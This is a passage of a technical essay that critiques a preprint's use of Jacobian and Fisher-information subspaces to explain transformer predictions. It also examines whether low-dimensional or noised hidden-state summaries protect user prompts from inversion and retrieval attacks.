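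Bell's preprint also contains a "fiber analysis", which compares the features active in GPT-2 Small for pairs of prompts with nearly the same next-token probabilities. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's computation with only a few active units at a time. Over 100 pairs, the average overlap was 0.495 for features whose removal changes the output and 0.413 for those whose removal has no effect. In geometry, a fiber would be a surface of states that share an output, and measuring its dimension, d − r, would give the local rank. Bell's overlaps compare separate prompts, which may have distant hidden states, and they do not give the dimension of any such surface.

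It is also unclear how similar the outputs in these pairs were. According to the table, every pair has a KL divergence below 0.05 nats, but the mean for "the full set", which the table doesn't define, is 1.975 nats.

Elsewhere, Bell writes that the practical rank of next-token prediction at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small is "empirically close to" 768. This would fit the exact rank of 767, but Bell makes the claim to explain why a trained compression lost so much accuracy, and he gives no Jacobian spectrum to support it. In his gradient covariance for the same layer, 256 directions hold 74% of the energy. This doesn't refute the claim, because a spectrum averaged over prompts doesn't show how many directions matter for any single prompt.

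## Do the directions found this way explain what the model does?

The directions explain part of what GPT-2 does, but the evidence for larger models is weak. When Bell kept only the 128 directions to which GPT-2 Small's output responds most strongly, the predictions changed much less than when he kept 128 random directions. In Mistral-7B, deleting the 128 strongest directions hardly changed the predictions, but he had estimated those directions from only 200 prompts, and they barely carry over to new ones. The method is also limited in principle, because the Jacobian describes only small changes, while experiments on what a model uses usually delete or replace a whole component.

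### Small changes and deletions

Deleting a component changes the hidden state from h to h + δ. The resulting change in the logits is the average of Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, along the straight line between these two states. The Jacobian at h therefore predicts the effect of the deletion only if J stays nearly the same along the line. Otherwise, the prediction can be much too high or much too low.

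The first-order estimate of a deletion's effect can be too high. Suppose an output equals x(1 − x) and x is currently 1. The slope there is −1, so the estimated effect of setting x to 0 is an increase of 1. But the output is 0 at both values, so the deletion changes nothing.

Softmax often produces the opposite error. If the logits of two tokens differ by 10, the model gives the more likely token a probability of 99.995%. The Fisher formula ½δᵀFδ predicts that closing the gap produces a KL divergence of 0.0023 nats. The actual divergence is 0.69 nats, about 300 times as much, because the two tokens become equally likely. A small change does have almost no effect, since the first token remains far more likely.

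Bell's gradient covariances have the same limitation. When the model confidently predicts the correct token, the directions that keep that token ranked first add almost nothing to the covariance, even though deleting them could change the prediction completely.

### Deleting the most sensitive directions

Bell took the 128 strongest directions of each model's gradient covariance at the middle layer. They span the high-sensitivity subspace, P_B, and P_I is its orthogonal complement. He split hidden states into these two parts, inserted one part alone at the middle layer, and ran the remaining layers normally. The table gives the median KL divergence, in nats, between the original next-token probabilities and the new ones.

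| Model | Width | P_B deleted | Only P_B kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 6.82 | 4.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.013 | 3.77 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5,120 | 0.058 | 8.85 |

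In the GPT-2 models, deleting P_B does more damage than deleting everything else. In the other six, deleting P_B has little effect.

Bell points out that the Fisher formula does not predict the second pattern. Deleting P_B changes the state only along the directions to which the output is supposed to respond most, so the formula should give a large divergence. He concludes that the later layers of these models compensate for the missing part, which a local approximation cannot capture. In another appendix he suggests that training has made Mistral-7B robust to this change. Both explanations are possible, as the example x(1 − x) shows, but the experiment does not distinguish them from simpler ones.

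One simpler explanation is that P_B is not very sensitive on new prompts. In the split-half test, Mistral-7B's top 128 directions held 99% of the energy in their own sample but only 6.7% in new prompts. For a component of a given length that points in a typical direction within P_B, the predicted divergence is proportional to this share, so using the share for new prompts lowers the prediction by a factor of 15. The later layers may therefore have much less to compensate for than Bell assumes.

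The pattern in the table also correlates with the number of prompts relative to hidden dimensions. Bell used 2,000 prompts for the first six models and 200 for the last three. Only the three GPT-2 models have more prompts than hidden dimensions, and only they get much worse when P_B is deleted. But sample size is unlikely to explain everything. GPT-2 XL and TinyLlama have similar ratios of prompts to dimensions (1.25 and 0.98), yet deleting P_B makes GPT-2 XL worse by 7.01 nats and TinyLlama by only 0.006.

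The concentration of the gradients does not explain the difference either, since it is nearly the same in GPT-2 Small and TinyLlama. Bell again points to newer components and longer training. But the GPT-2 models differ from most of the others in several of these respects at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters.

Another possible cause is that Bell deletes a component by setting its coordinates to zero, even if they are far from zero in every text. Suppose one coordinate equals 50 for every prompt. It contains no information about the prompt, but later layers may depend on it, and setting it to zero produces a state unlike any the model normally computes. Setting each coordinate to its average over many prompts instead would remove only the differences between prompts. If that did far less damage in GPT-2, much of the damage in the table would come from the unusual state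 rather than from lost information.

### Subspaces of equal size

The table's two columns are for subspaces of very different sizes. In Mistral-7B, deleting P_B leaves 3,968 dimensions, while keeping only P_B leaves 128. Most ways of dividing the state into parts of these sizes would probably favour the larger part, so the difference between 0.065 and 5.29 nats does not show that a direction in P_I matters more than a direction in P_B.

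To find out whether the sensitive directions are special, one has to compare them with the same number of random directions. Bell made this comparison at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, for several values of k, the number of directions in P_B. These are again KL divergences in nats:

| k | Only the top k directions kept | Only k random directions kept | Top k directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.18 | 10.72 | 2.28 |
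| 64 | 3.78 | 6.92 | 3.61 |
| 128 | 2.97 | 6.34 | 5.85 |
| 256 | 2.23 | 8.11 | 8.74 |

For every k, keeping the k most sensitive directions preserves the predictions much better than keeping k random ones. Deleting the sensitive directions is correspondingly harmful. When the top 256 are deleted, the remaining 512 preserve the predictions slightly less well than 256 random directions do. The sensitive directions also do better than random ones in GPT-2 Medium at layer 12. Keeping the top 64 changes the predictions by 6.11 nats, compared with 9.21 for 64 random directions. With 256 directions, the changes are 4.25 and 7.32 nats.

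P_B separates states about as well as a random subspace does, so its advantage seems to come from keeping a part of each state that is more useful to the later layers. Bell measured the distance between the state after the actual next token and the closest state after a different token. In GPT-2 Small, the top 128 directions preserve 39.4% of this distance and random ones preserve 40.8%.

Even so, 128 sensitive directions are far from enough to preserve the model's output. When Bell keeps only these directions, the model's most likely token stays the same for just 20% of prompts, compared with 9% when only random directions are kept and 10% when the sensitive ones are deleted. Keeping 256 sensitive directions raises the figure to 31%. These results suggest that the directions differ in how much they affect the output, rather than dividing into some that determine it and others that don't.

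The table also shows that the result of Bell's comparison depends on k. Deleting P_B is less harmful than keeping only P_B at k = 32, as in Mistral-7B, but more harmful at k = 128. GPT-2 Medium changes in the same way between k = 64 and k = 256. The contrast between GPT-2 and newer models therefore comes partly from using 128 directions for all of them, which is a sixth of the width of GPT-2 Small but a thirty-second of the width of Mistral-7B.

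Keeping more information does not always give better predictions. In GPT-2 Small, keeping 256 random directions gives worse predictions than keeping 128. Bell writes that random subspaces do uniformly worse than both P_B and P_I, but his figures for k = 256 contradict this. A projection tests both what information remains and how the later layers respond to a state they never received in training.

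For Mistral-7B, the most useful control would be to delete 128 random directions. If that also had an effect of about 0.065 nats, we could not conclude anything about sensitive directions in particular from the small effect of deleting P_B.

### Noise in Mistral-7B

Bell's noise experiments on Mistral-7B provide indirect evidence. When he restricted noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to P_I, leaving the 128 directions of P_B untouched, the median divergence fell only from 0.119 to 0.114 nats. The total length of the noise was almost the same with and without the restriction.

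Leaving out the supposedly most sensitive directions thus reduced the damage by only 4%. We can compare this with what the Fisher formula predicts for different shares of the sensitivity in P_B. Bell's preprint does not include this comparison.

| Assumed share of the sensitivity in P_B | Predicted divergence with noise only in P_I |
|---|---|
| 99.3%, as in the original sample | 0.001 |
| 6.7%, as in new prompts | 0.111 |
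| 3.1%, as in a random subspace | 0.115 |

The measured 0.114 lies between the last two predictions and is more than a hundred times the first. The formula underestimates the effect of this noise by a factor of nearly three, so the comparison is valid only if the formula's ratio is roughly right, but an error large enough to reconcile the 99% figure with the measurement seems implausible. For new prompts, P_B in Mistral-7B is probably not much more sensitive than any other set of 128 directions.

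Bell instead argues that noise in P_I is harmful because far more than 128 directions are needed to hold 95% of the energy. But he estimates that number at 96 for Mistral-7B. His explanation works only if the true number is much larger than his estimate, which would again mean that 200 prompts were too few to find the sensitive directions.

### Exchanging components between prompts

Bell replaced components with those from another prompt, rather than deleting them, for 25 pairs of prompts, A and B, in Mistral-7B. When he replaced the P_B component of A's state with B's, the predictions stayed almost the same. The median divergence from A's original prediction was 0.03 nats, and the most likely token was unchanged in 96% of pairs. When he replaced the P_I component instead, the median divergence was 5.91 nats from A's original prediction and 0.59 nats from B's.

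Bell concludes that the content the model uses to make its prediction is in P_I. He therefore prefers to call P_B the "Fisher subspace" rather than the "behavior subspace", though his tables still use "behavior". He compares P_B to a seismograph that responds most strongly to a narrow band of frequencies, while most of the earthquake's motion is outside that band.

The experiment has the same imbalance as the deletions. By Bell's estimate, P_B contains about 3% of the squared distance between prompts, about the same as a random subspace. Exchanging P_B therefore leaves the state very close to A, while exchanging P_I moves it almost all the way to B. This result would be unsurprising for any 128 directions. It refutes the idea that P_B alone carries the prediction, but it does not show that the directions in P_I are individually more important than those in P_B.

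The two exchanges also show that something outside the hidden state affects the output. One hybrid combines A's P_I with B's P_B, and the other swaps the prompts' roles. If only the hybrid state mattered and the pairs were in random order, both hybrids should agree equally often with the most likely token of the prompt that supplied their P_I. But the first agrees with A's most likely token in 96% of pairs, while the second agrees with B's in only 52%.

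A likely reason is that both hybrids were processed in the context of A. The later layers attend to the vectors at earlier positions, and if Bell inserted both hybrids into a run on A, those vectors still encoded A's text. B's state would then have to produce B's prediction in A's context. Inserting B's complete hidden state into the run on A would measure this effect, because any remaining difference from B's prediction would come from the other positions and not from either subspace.

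### Reading the state directly

The result of a deletion also depends on whether the remaining layers then process the altered state, as they do in the experiments above. A quicker method skips those layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to the middle-layer state. This shows which tokens the state already favours, but not what the later layers would do with it.

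The two methods can rank components in opposite orders. In an invented example without normalisation, the state is (1, 3), the unembedding reads a token's logit from the first entry, and the next layer adds the second entry to the first. Reading the state directly gives a logit of 1, all of it from the first entry. Reading it after the next layer gives a logit of 4, of which 1 comes from the first entry and 3 from the second.

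| Change to the state | Logit read directly | Logit after the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| First entry deleted | 0 | 3 |
| Second entry deleted | 1 | 1 |

Only the first entry seems to matter under the direct method, but the second matters three times as much as the first under the full method. The second entry holds information that the model has not yet moved to where the unembedding can read it.

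When k is much smaller than the width, the direct method plausibly makes P_I look more important for typical subspaces, but Bell's claim that it always does so is false. Bell argues that deleting a few directions barely rotates the state, so the logits are nearly the same after normalisation, whereas keeping only a few directions rotates it a lot. But in Bell's split-memory transformer, the logits depend only on a trunk of 128 of the 768 dimensions. If P_B coincides with the trunk, deleting it at the last layer destroys the prediction, even though five sixths of the dimensions remain.

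Bell uses this difference between methods to explain an earlier measurement on GPT-2 Medium, in which keeping only P_B was more harmful than deleting it. He suggests that the measurement may have used the direct method, and that the smaller k of 64 and the rounding of the state to 8 bits also contributed. But the smaller k may be enough to explain the result, because keeping only P_B was also more harmful than deleting it at k = 64 in his table without 8-bit rounding, and at k = 32 in GPT-2 Small with the remaining layers running normally.

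### Directions chosen by variance

A researcher can also choose directions by how much hidden states vary along them, and then test whether they affect the output. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, did this in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from six families. Guda first identifies the token that the model predicts and takes its row of the unembedding matrix as a reference direction. The method then divides the hidden state into four perpendicular parts:

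| Part | How Guda chose it | Reported role or effect of disrupting it |
|---|---|---|
| P | The unembedding direction of the predicted token | Serves as the reference direction |
| D | The directions of greatest variance across prompts, once P is removed | The output changes at once, often with a different framing of the task |
| S | The directions of next greatest variance | The output changes several tokens later and keeps its framing |
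| F | Everything else, usually thousands of dimensions | Generation depends on it at every step |

Only the interventions in the third column test what the parts do; the second column contains no measurement of effects. D and S come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states of different prompts vary most. P comes from the model's weights and is, up to the learned gains, the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to the normalised final state. Guda keeps the same direction at earlier layers, so P corresponds to the direct method of reading a state, not to the gradient through the remaining layers.

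Guda orders the parts by "proximity" to the prediction, measured by variance rather than angle. D, S and F are all exactly perpendicular to P. Guda also finds that, before P is removed, the directions of greatest variance are nearly perpendicular to it. We should expect this of unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 89°.

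Guda reports that P, D and S together have fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-token answer, and that this number does not grow with the width of the model. Guda interprets these parts as a narrow interface through which the model makes its predictions. But the effective dimension is a participation ratio of variance, so more varied prompts give a higher number, as Guda notes. The procedure also restricts D to between 2 and 12 directions. The figure therefore describes how a set of states varies, and the Jacobian could still have nearly full rank.

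The interventions provide better evidence about function. Guda rotated the coordinates within a part, which changes its direction but not its length, and repeated this throughout text generation. D and S differ in timing, and a measurement of next-token sensitivity alone would miss part of this difference.

However, the rotations do not show that the output is more sensitive to D than to S. A random rotation typically moves a component by about 1.4 times its length. If a state has a longer component in D, rotating D changes the state more, and this alone could make the output diverge sooner. Comparing sensitivity would require moving both components by the same distance. Directions with low variance can still matter, since F has the least variance per dimension and the models still depend on it.

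Guda's emphasis on direction over length is consistent with the normalisation at the last layer, which almost cancels changes in the length of h. Guda also cites experiments by Vardhan and Sai Teja in which changing the angle of a hidden state harmed language modelling far more than an equally large change in its length.

### Features that are active and features that matter

Bell also tested whether the features the cross-layer transcoder finds in GPT-2 Small affect the output. He sampled 50 features from each of the 12 layers, switched each one off individually, and measured the resulting KL divergence.

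Of the 600 features, 570 had a score of exactly zero. Bell calls these "scaffold" features and the other 30 "backbone" features. The scaffold features had a higher median peak activation, 30.1 against 25.2, so strong activity did not indicate a strong effect. One of the most active scaffold features responds to full stops in many kinds of text. The backbone feature with the highest score, 0.094, responds to full stops before phrases such as "She added", and switching it off disrupts the model's prediction of the verb that introduces the quotation.

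The exact zeros need an explanation. GPT-2 Small's exact rank should be close to its full width, so almost any change to the state should have at least a small effect. A feature could still score zero if it was inactive on the test prompts or if rounding hid its effect. All 30 backbone features are in layers 0, 3, 6 and 9. Bell takes this as evidence that the computation relevant to the output happens at particular stages, but the same spacing would appear if he had computed scores only for every third layer.

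Bell's figures do not support his further claim that small edits to a prompt change the scaffold features but not the backbone features. For the prompt "The capital of France is", 84.5% of active features are scaffold features. Removing the capital letter at the start switches 1,408 features on or off, of which 82.5% are scaffold features. Nearly 250 backbone features therefore change too, slightly more than one would expect if the edit affected both types at the same rate.

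Researchers can still test individual features this way. This is useful because, as the examples show, two features that respond to the same punctuation mark can have very different effects on the next token, and their activity alone would not distinguish them.

### How an intervention can mislead

Even a large effect does not show that a model normally uses the direction in question. An invented example with three entries makes the problem clear. Suppose the output is 2h₂ + h₃, and two kinds of prompt produce these states:

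| Kind of prompt | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The model distinguishes the prompts through h₃. The entry h₁ also differs between the prompts, but the output does not depend on it. The entry h₂ would affect the output, but it is zero for every prompt.

Replacing A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with B's changes that component from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5, 0), so the state becomes (0, −1, 1) and the output becomes −1, the same as for B. The intervention works by using the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which never changes in normal use. Exchanging h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. A researcher who saw the output change might mistakenly conclude that the model stores the difference between A and B along (1, 1, 0).

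The Jacobian does not prevent this mistake. It is (0, 2, 1) at every state, so the output is twice as sensitive to h₂ as to h₃, even though no prompt changes h₂. Along (1, 0, 1), the direction in which A and B differ, the whole response comes from h₃. A test of normal use therefore has to combine sensitivity with the variation that prompts produce, and then check each part of any direction that seems to work separately.

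### What a kernel can rule out

A kernel gives stronger evidence that the model does not use a property than a sensitive direction gives that it does. If the rank is constant near a state, the nearby states with the same output form a surface, and a property that varies only within that surface has no effect on the chosen logits there. For example, the memory entries at the last layer of the split-memory transformer cannot influence the next token, even if a probe can read information from them.

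The conclusion holds only for the chosen horizon and continuation. The model could still use the same property from an earlier position. In GPT-2, the exact kernel normally contains only the direction that changes every entry of the hidden state by the same amount, so it rules out very little.

Weak directions are more common, and measuring the response to them along the whole path can also rule out an effect. If the response to a direction stays below s at every state on a line of length L, the logits cannot change by more than sL. Measuring only at the starting point gives no such limit, as the example of two logits with a gap of 10 shows for probabilities.

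One can describe a strong direction by the tokens whose logits it raises and lowers, and Golden's strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words. But this describes the direction's effect on the output, not the information it represents. For example, raising the logit of "Paris" could reflect knowledge of France's capital or a city mentioned earlier in the text.

The strongest directions can also mix several features. Suppose one output equals feature a, which the model stores along (1, 0), and another equals feature b, which it stores along (0.6, 0.8). The largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is then 1.6, for the direction halfway between the two, and the other is 0.4, for the direction of their difference. Neither eigenvector lies along a feature's direction. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and the feature directions are not, so the eigenvectors could not match both features.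 Even without this mixing, the coordinates of the local summary are not unique.

Bell advises against interpreting individual eigenvectors, because they depend on the sample, and recommends comparing the overall spectra of different models. Sensitivity, which he proposes as a criterion for choosing features, works better as a test of features found by other methods. In the example, a step of length 1 along either feature's direction gives the same squared response, 1.36, so the matrix correctly ranks a and b as equally important, although its eigenvectors do not identify them. In a real model, a researcher would then have to switch off each feature to see whether the ranking also holds for large changes.

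## Does a lower-dimensional summary disclose less about the prompt?

A lower-dimensional summary can disclose less about the prompt, but noise or rounding must also limit what an attacker learns from it, because even a single number of unlimited precision can identify every prompt. Bell argues that releasing a summary with r coordinates allows a better balance between usefulness and privacy than releasing all d entries of the state. He supports this with one theorem about noise on the full state and another about noise on a summary.

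### What a stored state reveals

Operators may log hidden states, index them for search, or cache them to save computation. An outsider who obtains these states may be able to work out what users wrote. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to last-position states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different states.

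The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, real-analytic components, and random initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. It also assumes that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, different prompts all produce different hidden states with probability one.

The proof resembles the earlier argument that random weights make D invertible. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-position states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If their last tokens differ, the layers can copy the last token's input vector. If the prompts differ only earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ. Random initial weights therefore separate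 the prompts with probability one. The weights still have a density after each training step, so training makes two prompts' states coincide with probability zero.

Someone could still build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector. The theorem as stated also assumes exact arithmetic and does not cover Adam, the variant of gradient descent that developers use to train most language models. A GPT-2 Small state stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 12,288 bits, but specifying an arbitrary 1,024-token prompt takes about 16,000. Some of these prompts must therefore share a stored state, though nearly all 1,024-token prompts are random strings that nobody would write.

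Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. In Mistral-7B, the closest pair was 0.187 apart at the middle layer and 1.274 apart at the last layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

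If every prompt produces a different state, the state identifies the prompt in principle, but an attacker still needs a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues devised an algorithm, SIPIT, for attackers who have the states at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until the model produces the observed first state, then repeats this for each later token. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in 28 seconds on average. It tolerates errors in the states as long as each error is smaller than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens.

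Bell describes SIPIT as working from the last-position state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. In Bell's own tests on GPT-2 Small, a network trained on 500,000 last-position states recovered 7.8% of the tokens in new prompts and never a complete 32-token prompt. A similar network that received the states at all 32 positions recovered 94% of the prompts exactly. A single state is much easier to exploit if the attacker has a list of candidate prompts, because the attacker can compute the state for each candidate and choose the closest match. Bell uses this retrieval attack in most of his tests.

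### Why few dimensions can still identify a prompt

Suppose the attacker has a list of 50,000 candidate prompts, and the operator reduces each state to one number by multiplying its entries by fixed random weights and adding the results. Two different states get the same number only if the weight vector is perpendicular to their difference, which has probability zero. All 50,000 numbers therefore differ, so this one-dimensional linear summary identifies every prompt on the list.

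Rounding the summary can reduce the number of prompts an attacker identifies. Suppose the 50,000 numbers fall at random across an interval, and the operator rounds them to 16 bits, or 65,536 evenly spaced values. Some prompts then share a value, but an attacker who guesses among those still identifies about 70% of all prompts. With 8 bits, the summary still has one dimension but only 256 possible values, so the attacker can be right for at most 256 prompts, or 0.5%.

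A sufficient summary must also disclose everything about the prompt that the output does. At the last layer, where the logits depend only on h, the summary must differ for any two prompts with different logits. Two prompts are unlikely to have exactly the same logits, so without noise or rounding, a sufficient summary would identify the prompt almost as reliably as the full state. Nikolaou and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained networks approximately reconstructed prompts from next-token probabilities alone.

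### Noise on the full state

Noise in a high-dimensional space hides a state less well than its length suggests. In Mistral-7B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every entry of the hidden state is typically longer than the distance between neighbouring states, 5.13. But only the noise along the line between two candidate states can make an attacker confuse them, and its standard deviation is 0.1. The states are 51 standard deviations apart, so the attacker practically never confuses them.

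When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the same states are still 5 standard deviations apart, and the attacker would choose the wrong one about 0.5% of the time. At this noise level, Bell's attack found the right prompt among 500 candidates 93.6% of the time, even though the noise changed the predictions by 7.1 nats on average.

Bell also tried concentrating the noise in 128 directions where it seemed to hide the most about the prompt for a given effect on the predictions. This reduced the success rate to 7% for an attacker who compared ordinary distances, with about the same KL divergence. But an attacker who knew which directions contained the noise succeeded 100% of the time by ignoring them and using the others, which were still exact.

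Theorem 13 therefore considers Gaussian noise that covers all directions, with any covariance matrix Σ. The expected effect on the predictions, according to the Fisher formula, must stay within a budget of K nats:

½ tr(FΣ) ≤ K.

If Δ is the difference between two states, the attacker's signal is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, the squared distance between them measured in standard deviations of the noise. The theorem states that among all differences with ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ², at least one has a signal of

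ρ²d/(2K) or more.

To prove this, Bell rescales the coordinates so that F becomes the identity matrix. The noise then has total variance at most 2K across d directions, so in some direction its variance is at most 2K/d. A difference of length ρ in that direction has the stated signal. The operator does best in the worst case by spreading the noise equally over the rescaled directions, which means choosing Σ = (2K/d)F⁻¹.

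For GPT-2 Small with ρ = 1 and K = 1, the worst-case signal is at least 384. The two states are then almost 20 standard deviations apart, so the attacker confuses them less than once in 10²² attempts. Moving from one state to the other changes the predictions by at most half a nat, according to the Fisher formula.

However, as Bell acknowledges, the worst-case difference may not occur between any two real prompts. If the eigenvalue of F in some direction is one millionth, the condition with ρ = 1 allows differences of length 1,000 in that direction, but real states may never be that far apart along it.

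The factor d also depends on the assumption that F has full rank, which Bell ensures by adding a small constant to its diagonal. If the same d − r directions instead have no effect on the output at any state, the operator can add as much noise as necessary to them without using any of the budget, and only the other r directions have to share it. The bound for differences in those r directions becomes ρ²r/(2K). Hiding the d − r directions (the kernel) in noise would protect the prompt about as well as leaving them out of the release.

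Theorem 13 therefore does not explain why all of Bell's 1,536 noise settings failed. A setting passed if the model's most likely token stayed the same for at least half the prompts and no attack succeeded more than half the time. When he lowered the first requirement to 20% of prompts, still none passed, and at 10% three did. One type of noise, which was stronger in the entries that affected the output less, limited every attack to a success rate of 0.1% at all 32 model layers tested. But it changed GPT-2 Small's predictions by 9.5 to 13.6 nats, depending on the layer. Giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability would change them by at most 10.8 nats.

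### Noise on a summary

Bell's Theorem 19 gives an upper limit on what an attacker can learn about a prompt from a noisy summary. The operator computes r coordinates q(h) and releases Z = q(h) + η, where η is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The limit applies to the mutual information I(X; Z), which is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about the prompt X. Identifying one of 50,000 equally likely prompts takes ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

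By a standard result of information theory, a coordinate whose variance across prompts is s times that of the noise can carry at most ½ ln(1 + s) nats. If Λ is an upper bound on the covariance matrix of the coordinates, their total variance is at most tr Λ. The sum of the limits is largest when every coordinate has the same share of this variance, so

I(X; Z) ≤ (r/2) ln(1 + tr Λ/(rσ²)).

Fano's inequality converts this into a minimum error rate for any attack. For N equally likely prompts,

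P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(X; Z) + ln 2)/ln N.

Bell writes this with the entropy of the prompts, their average uncertainty, in place of ln N. These are equal when all prompts are equally likely, but otherwise his version can be false. Suppose one prompt accounts for half of all requests and 50,000 others share the rest equally. An attacker who sees nothing and always guesses the common prompt is wrong half the time, but Bell's version gives an error rate of at least 89%.

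For 50,000 equally likely prompts, the inequality guarantees an error rate of at least 50% if I(X; Z) is at most ½ ln 50,000 − ln 2, or 4.72 nats. This condition holds if the average signal-to-noise ratio, tr Λ/(rσ²), is at most 12,500^(1/r) − 1. The table gives this limit for several values of r. Its last two columns assume the same ratio in every coordinate, and the last column gives the share of the summary's variance that remains as error after the best linear correction for the noise.

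| Coordinates | Highest signal-to-noise ratio | Standard deviation of noise relative to signal | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,499 | 0.009 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 9.6 | 0.32 | 9.5% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 55% |
| 32 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 128 | 0.076 | 3.6 | 93% |
| 768 | 0.012 | 9.0 | 98.8% |

With 32 coordinates, the guarantee allows a ratio about 28 times as high as with 768, but the noise must still be 1.7 times as large as the variation between prompts, and about three quarters of the summary's variance is lost. Since an ideal summary contains only what the output depends on, losing most of its variation would usually ruin the predictions. Against an attacker with this list of candidates, the guarantee leaves most of the summary intact only with very few coordinates, perhaps four. Bell suggests a higher range, 16 to 64, which could in principle combine moderate usefulness with moderate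 privacy.

These figures compare guaranteed limits on leakage, and a real attacker may learn much less than the limit allows. A release with a higher ratio could therefore still be private in practice, and a higher limit for the full state does not show that the full state leaks more. An upper limit also cannot establish that any leakage occurs, although Bell writes that the growth of this limit with width "forces the empty middle".

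The comparison between 32 and 768 coordinates also assumes that each coordinate has the same variance in both cases, so the summary leaves out about 96% of the state's total variance. If the 32 coordinates had the same total variance as the full state, the noise required in each coordinate would be almost the same, with a variance of at least 1/11 of the total for 32 coordinates and 1/9.5 for 768. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from leaving out variance, not from using fewer coordinates.

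The guarantee is much easier to achieve if the attacker knows less in advance. Suppose each of a prompt's 64 tokens could be any of 20 equally likely options. With 32 coordinates, the signal-to-noise ratio can be as high as about 380, so noise about 5% as large as the signal guarantees that exact reconstruction fails at least half the time. The same release would give no guarantee against an attacker who already knew that the prompt was one of 50,000 candidates.

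Someone who can't identify the exact prompt can still learn a lot about it. The 4.72 nats in the first example are enough to narrow 50,000 candidates down to about 450, or to answer six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user mentions an illness.

### Bounds on reconstruction error

Other researchers have used Fisher information to limit how accurately an attacker can reconstruct private data. Their Fisher matrix describes how strongly the released information responds to the private data, whereas F describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to the hidden state. For a noisy summary Z = q(h) + η, their matrix is AᵀA/σ², where A is the Jacobian of q.

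*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) uses the Cramér–Rao bound to study systems that encode data before sharing it. The bound applies to unbiased estimates, meaning those that are correct on average, and implies that their mean squared error per entry is at least one divided by the average diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix. If the summary projects 768 entries onto 32 perpendicular directions without stretching them, that average is 32/(768σ²), so the error is at least 24σ² per entry. No unbiased estimate of the other 736 directions is possible, because the released summary doesn't measure them directly.

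An attacker with a list of candidate prompts can still recover the rest of the state from a low-dimensional summary. They can find the prompt that matches the 32 coordinates, then run the model on it to compute the remaining 736. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* notes that most real attacks use prior knowledge about the data and are therefore biased. The Cramér–Rao bound does not apply to this attack, but Fano's inequality does.

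*Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (2021) applies the same bound to how much a trained model reveals about individual training examples. In experiments on four datasets, its measure identified examples vulnerable to attacks that infer a private attribute. But protecting training data does not protect new prompts. Bell fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model. He then ran a retrieval attack on the hidden states of 1,500 new prompts and identified every prompt.

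### From a local theorem to one encoder

Theorem 19 limits leakage for any encoder q with the stated variance, even one whose output is useless. The constant-rank theorem matters for the other half of Bell's argument, that the summary remains useful. For a sufficient q, he estimates the noise's effect on the predictions as (σ²/2) tr(F_q), where F_q is the Fisher matrix with respect to the summary's coordinates.

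But a release needs one encoder for all prompts, and a continuous encoder may need more than r coordinates, as the circle example showed. The behaviour map also holds the vectors at earlier positions fixed, although these differ between prompts. If the operator must store summaries for those positions too, an attacker may obtain them all. With 32 positions and 32 coordinates at each, the limit on leakage must cover 1,024 coordinates. For 50,000 prompts, this lowers the highest allowed signal-to-noise ratio from 0.34 to 0.009.

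A trained encoder and decoder also reproduce the state only approximately. If the reconstructed state differs from h by a small error e, the predictions change by about ½eᵀFe even without noise. Bell's formula omits this term, which was large in the encoders he trained.

The formula also applies only to small noise, whereas the guarantee for 32 coordinates requires noise larger than the variation between prompts. In Bell's measurements on GPT-2 Small's full state, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the median KL divergence about 25-fold, from 0.004 to 0.099 nats, as the formula predicts. For a rise from 2 to 5, the formula predicts about a sixfold increase, but the divergence less than doubled, from 1.98 to 3.78 nats. We therefore cannot use the formula to estimate how useful a summary would be with the noise that the guarantee requires.

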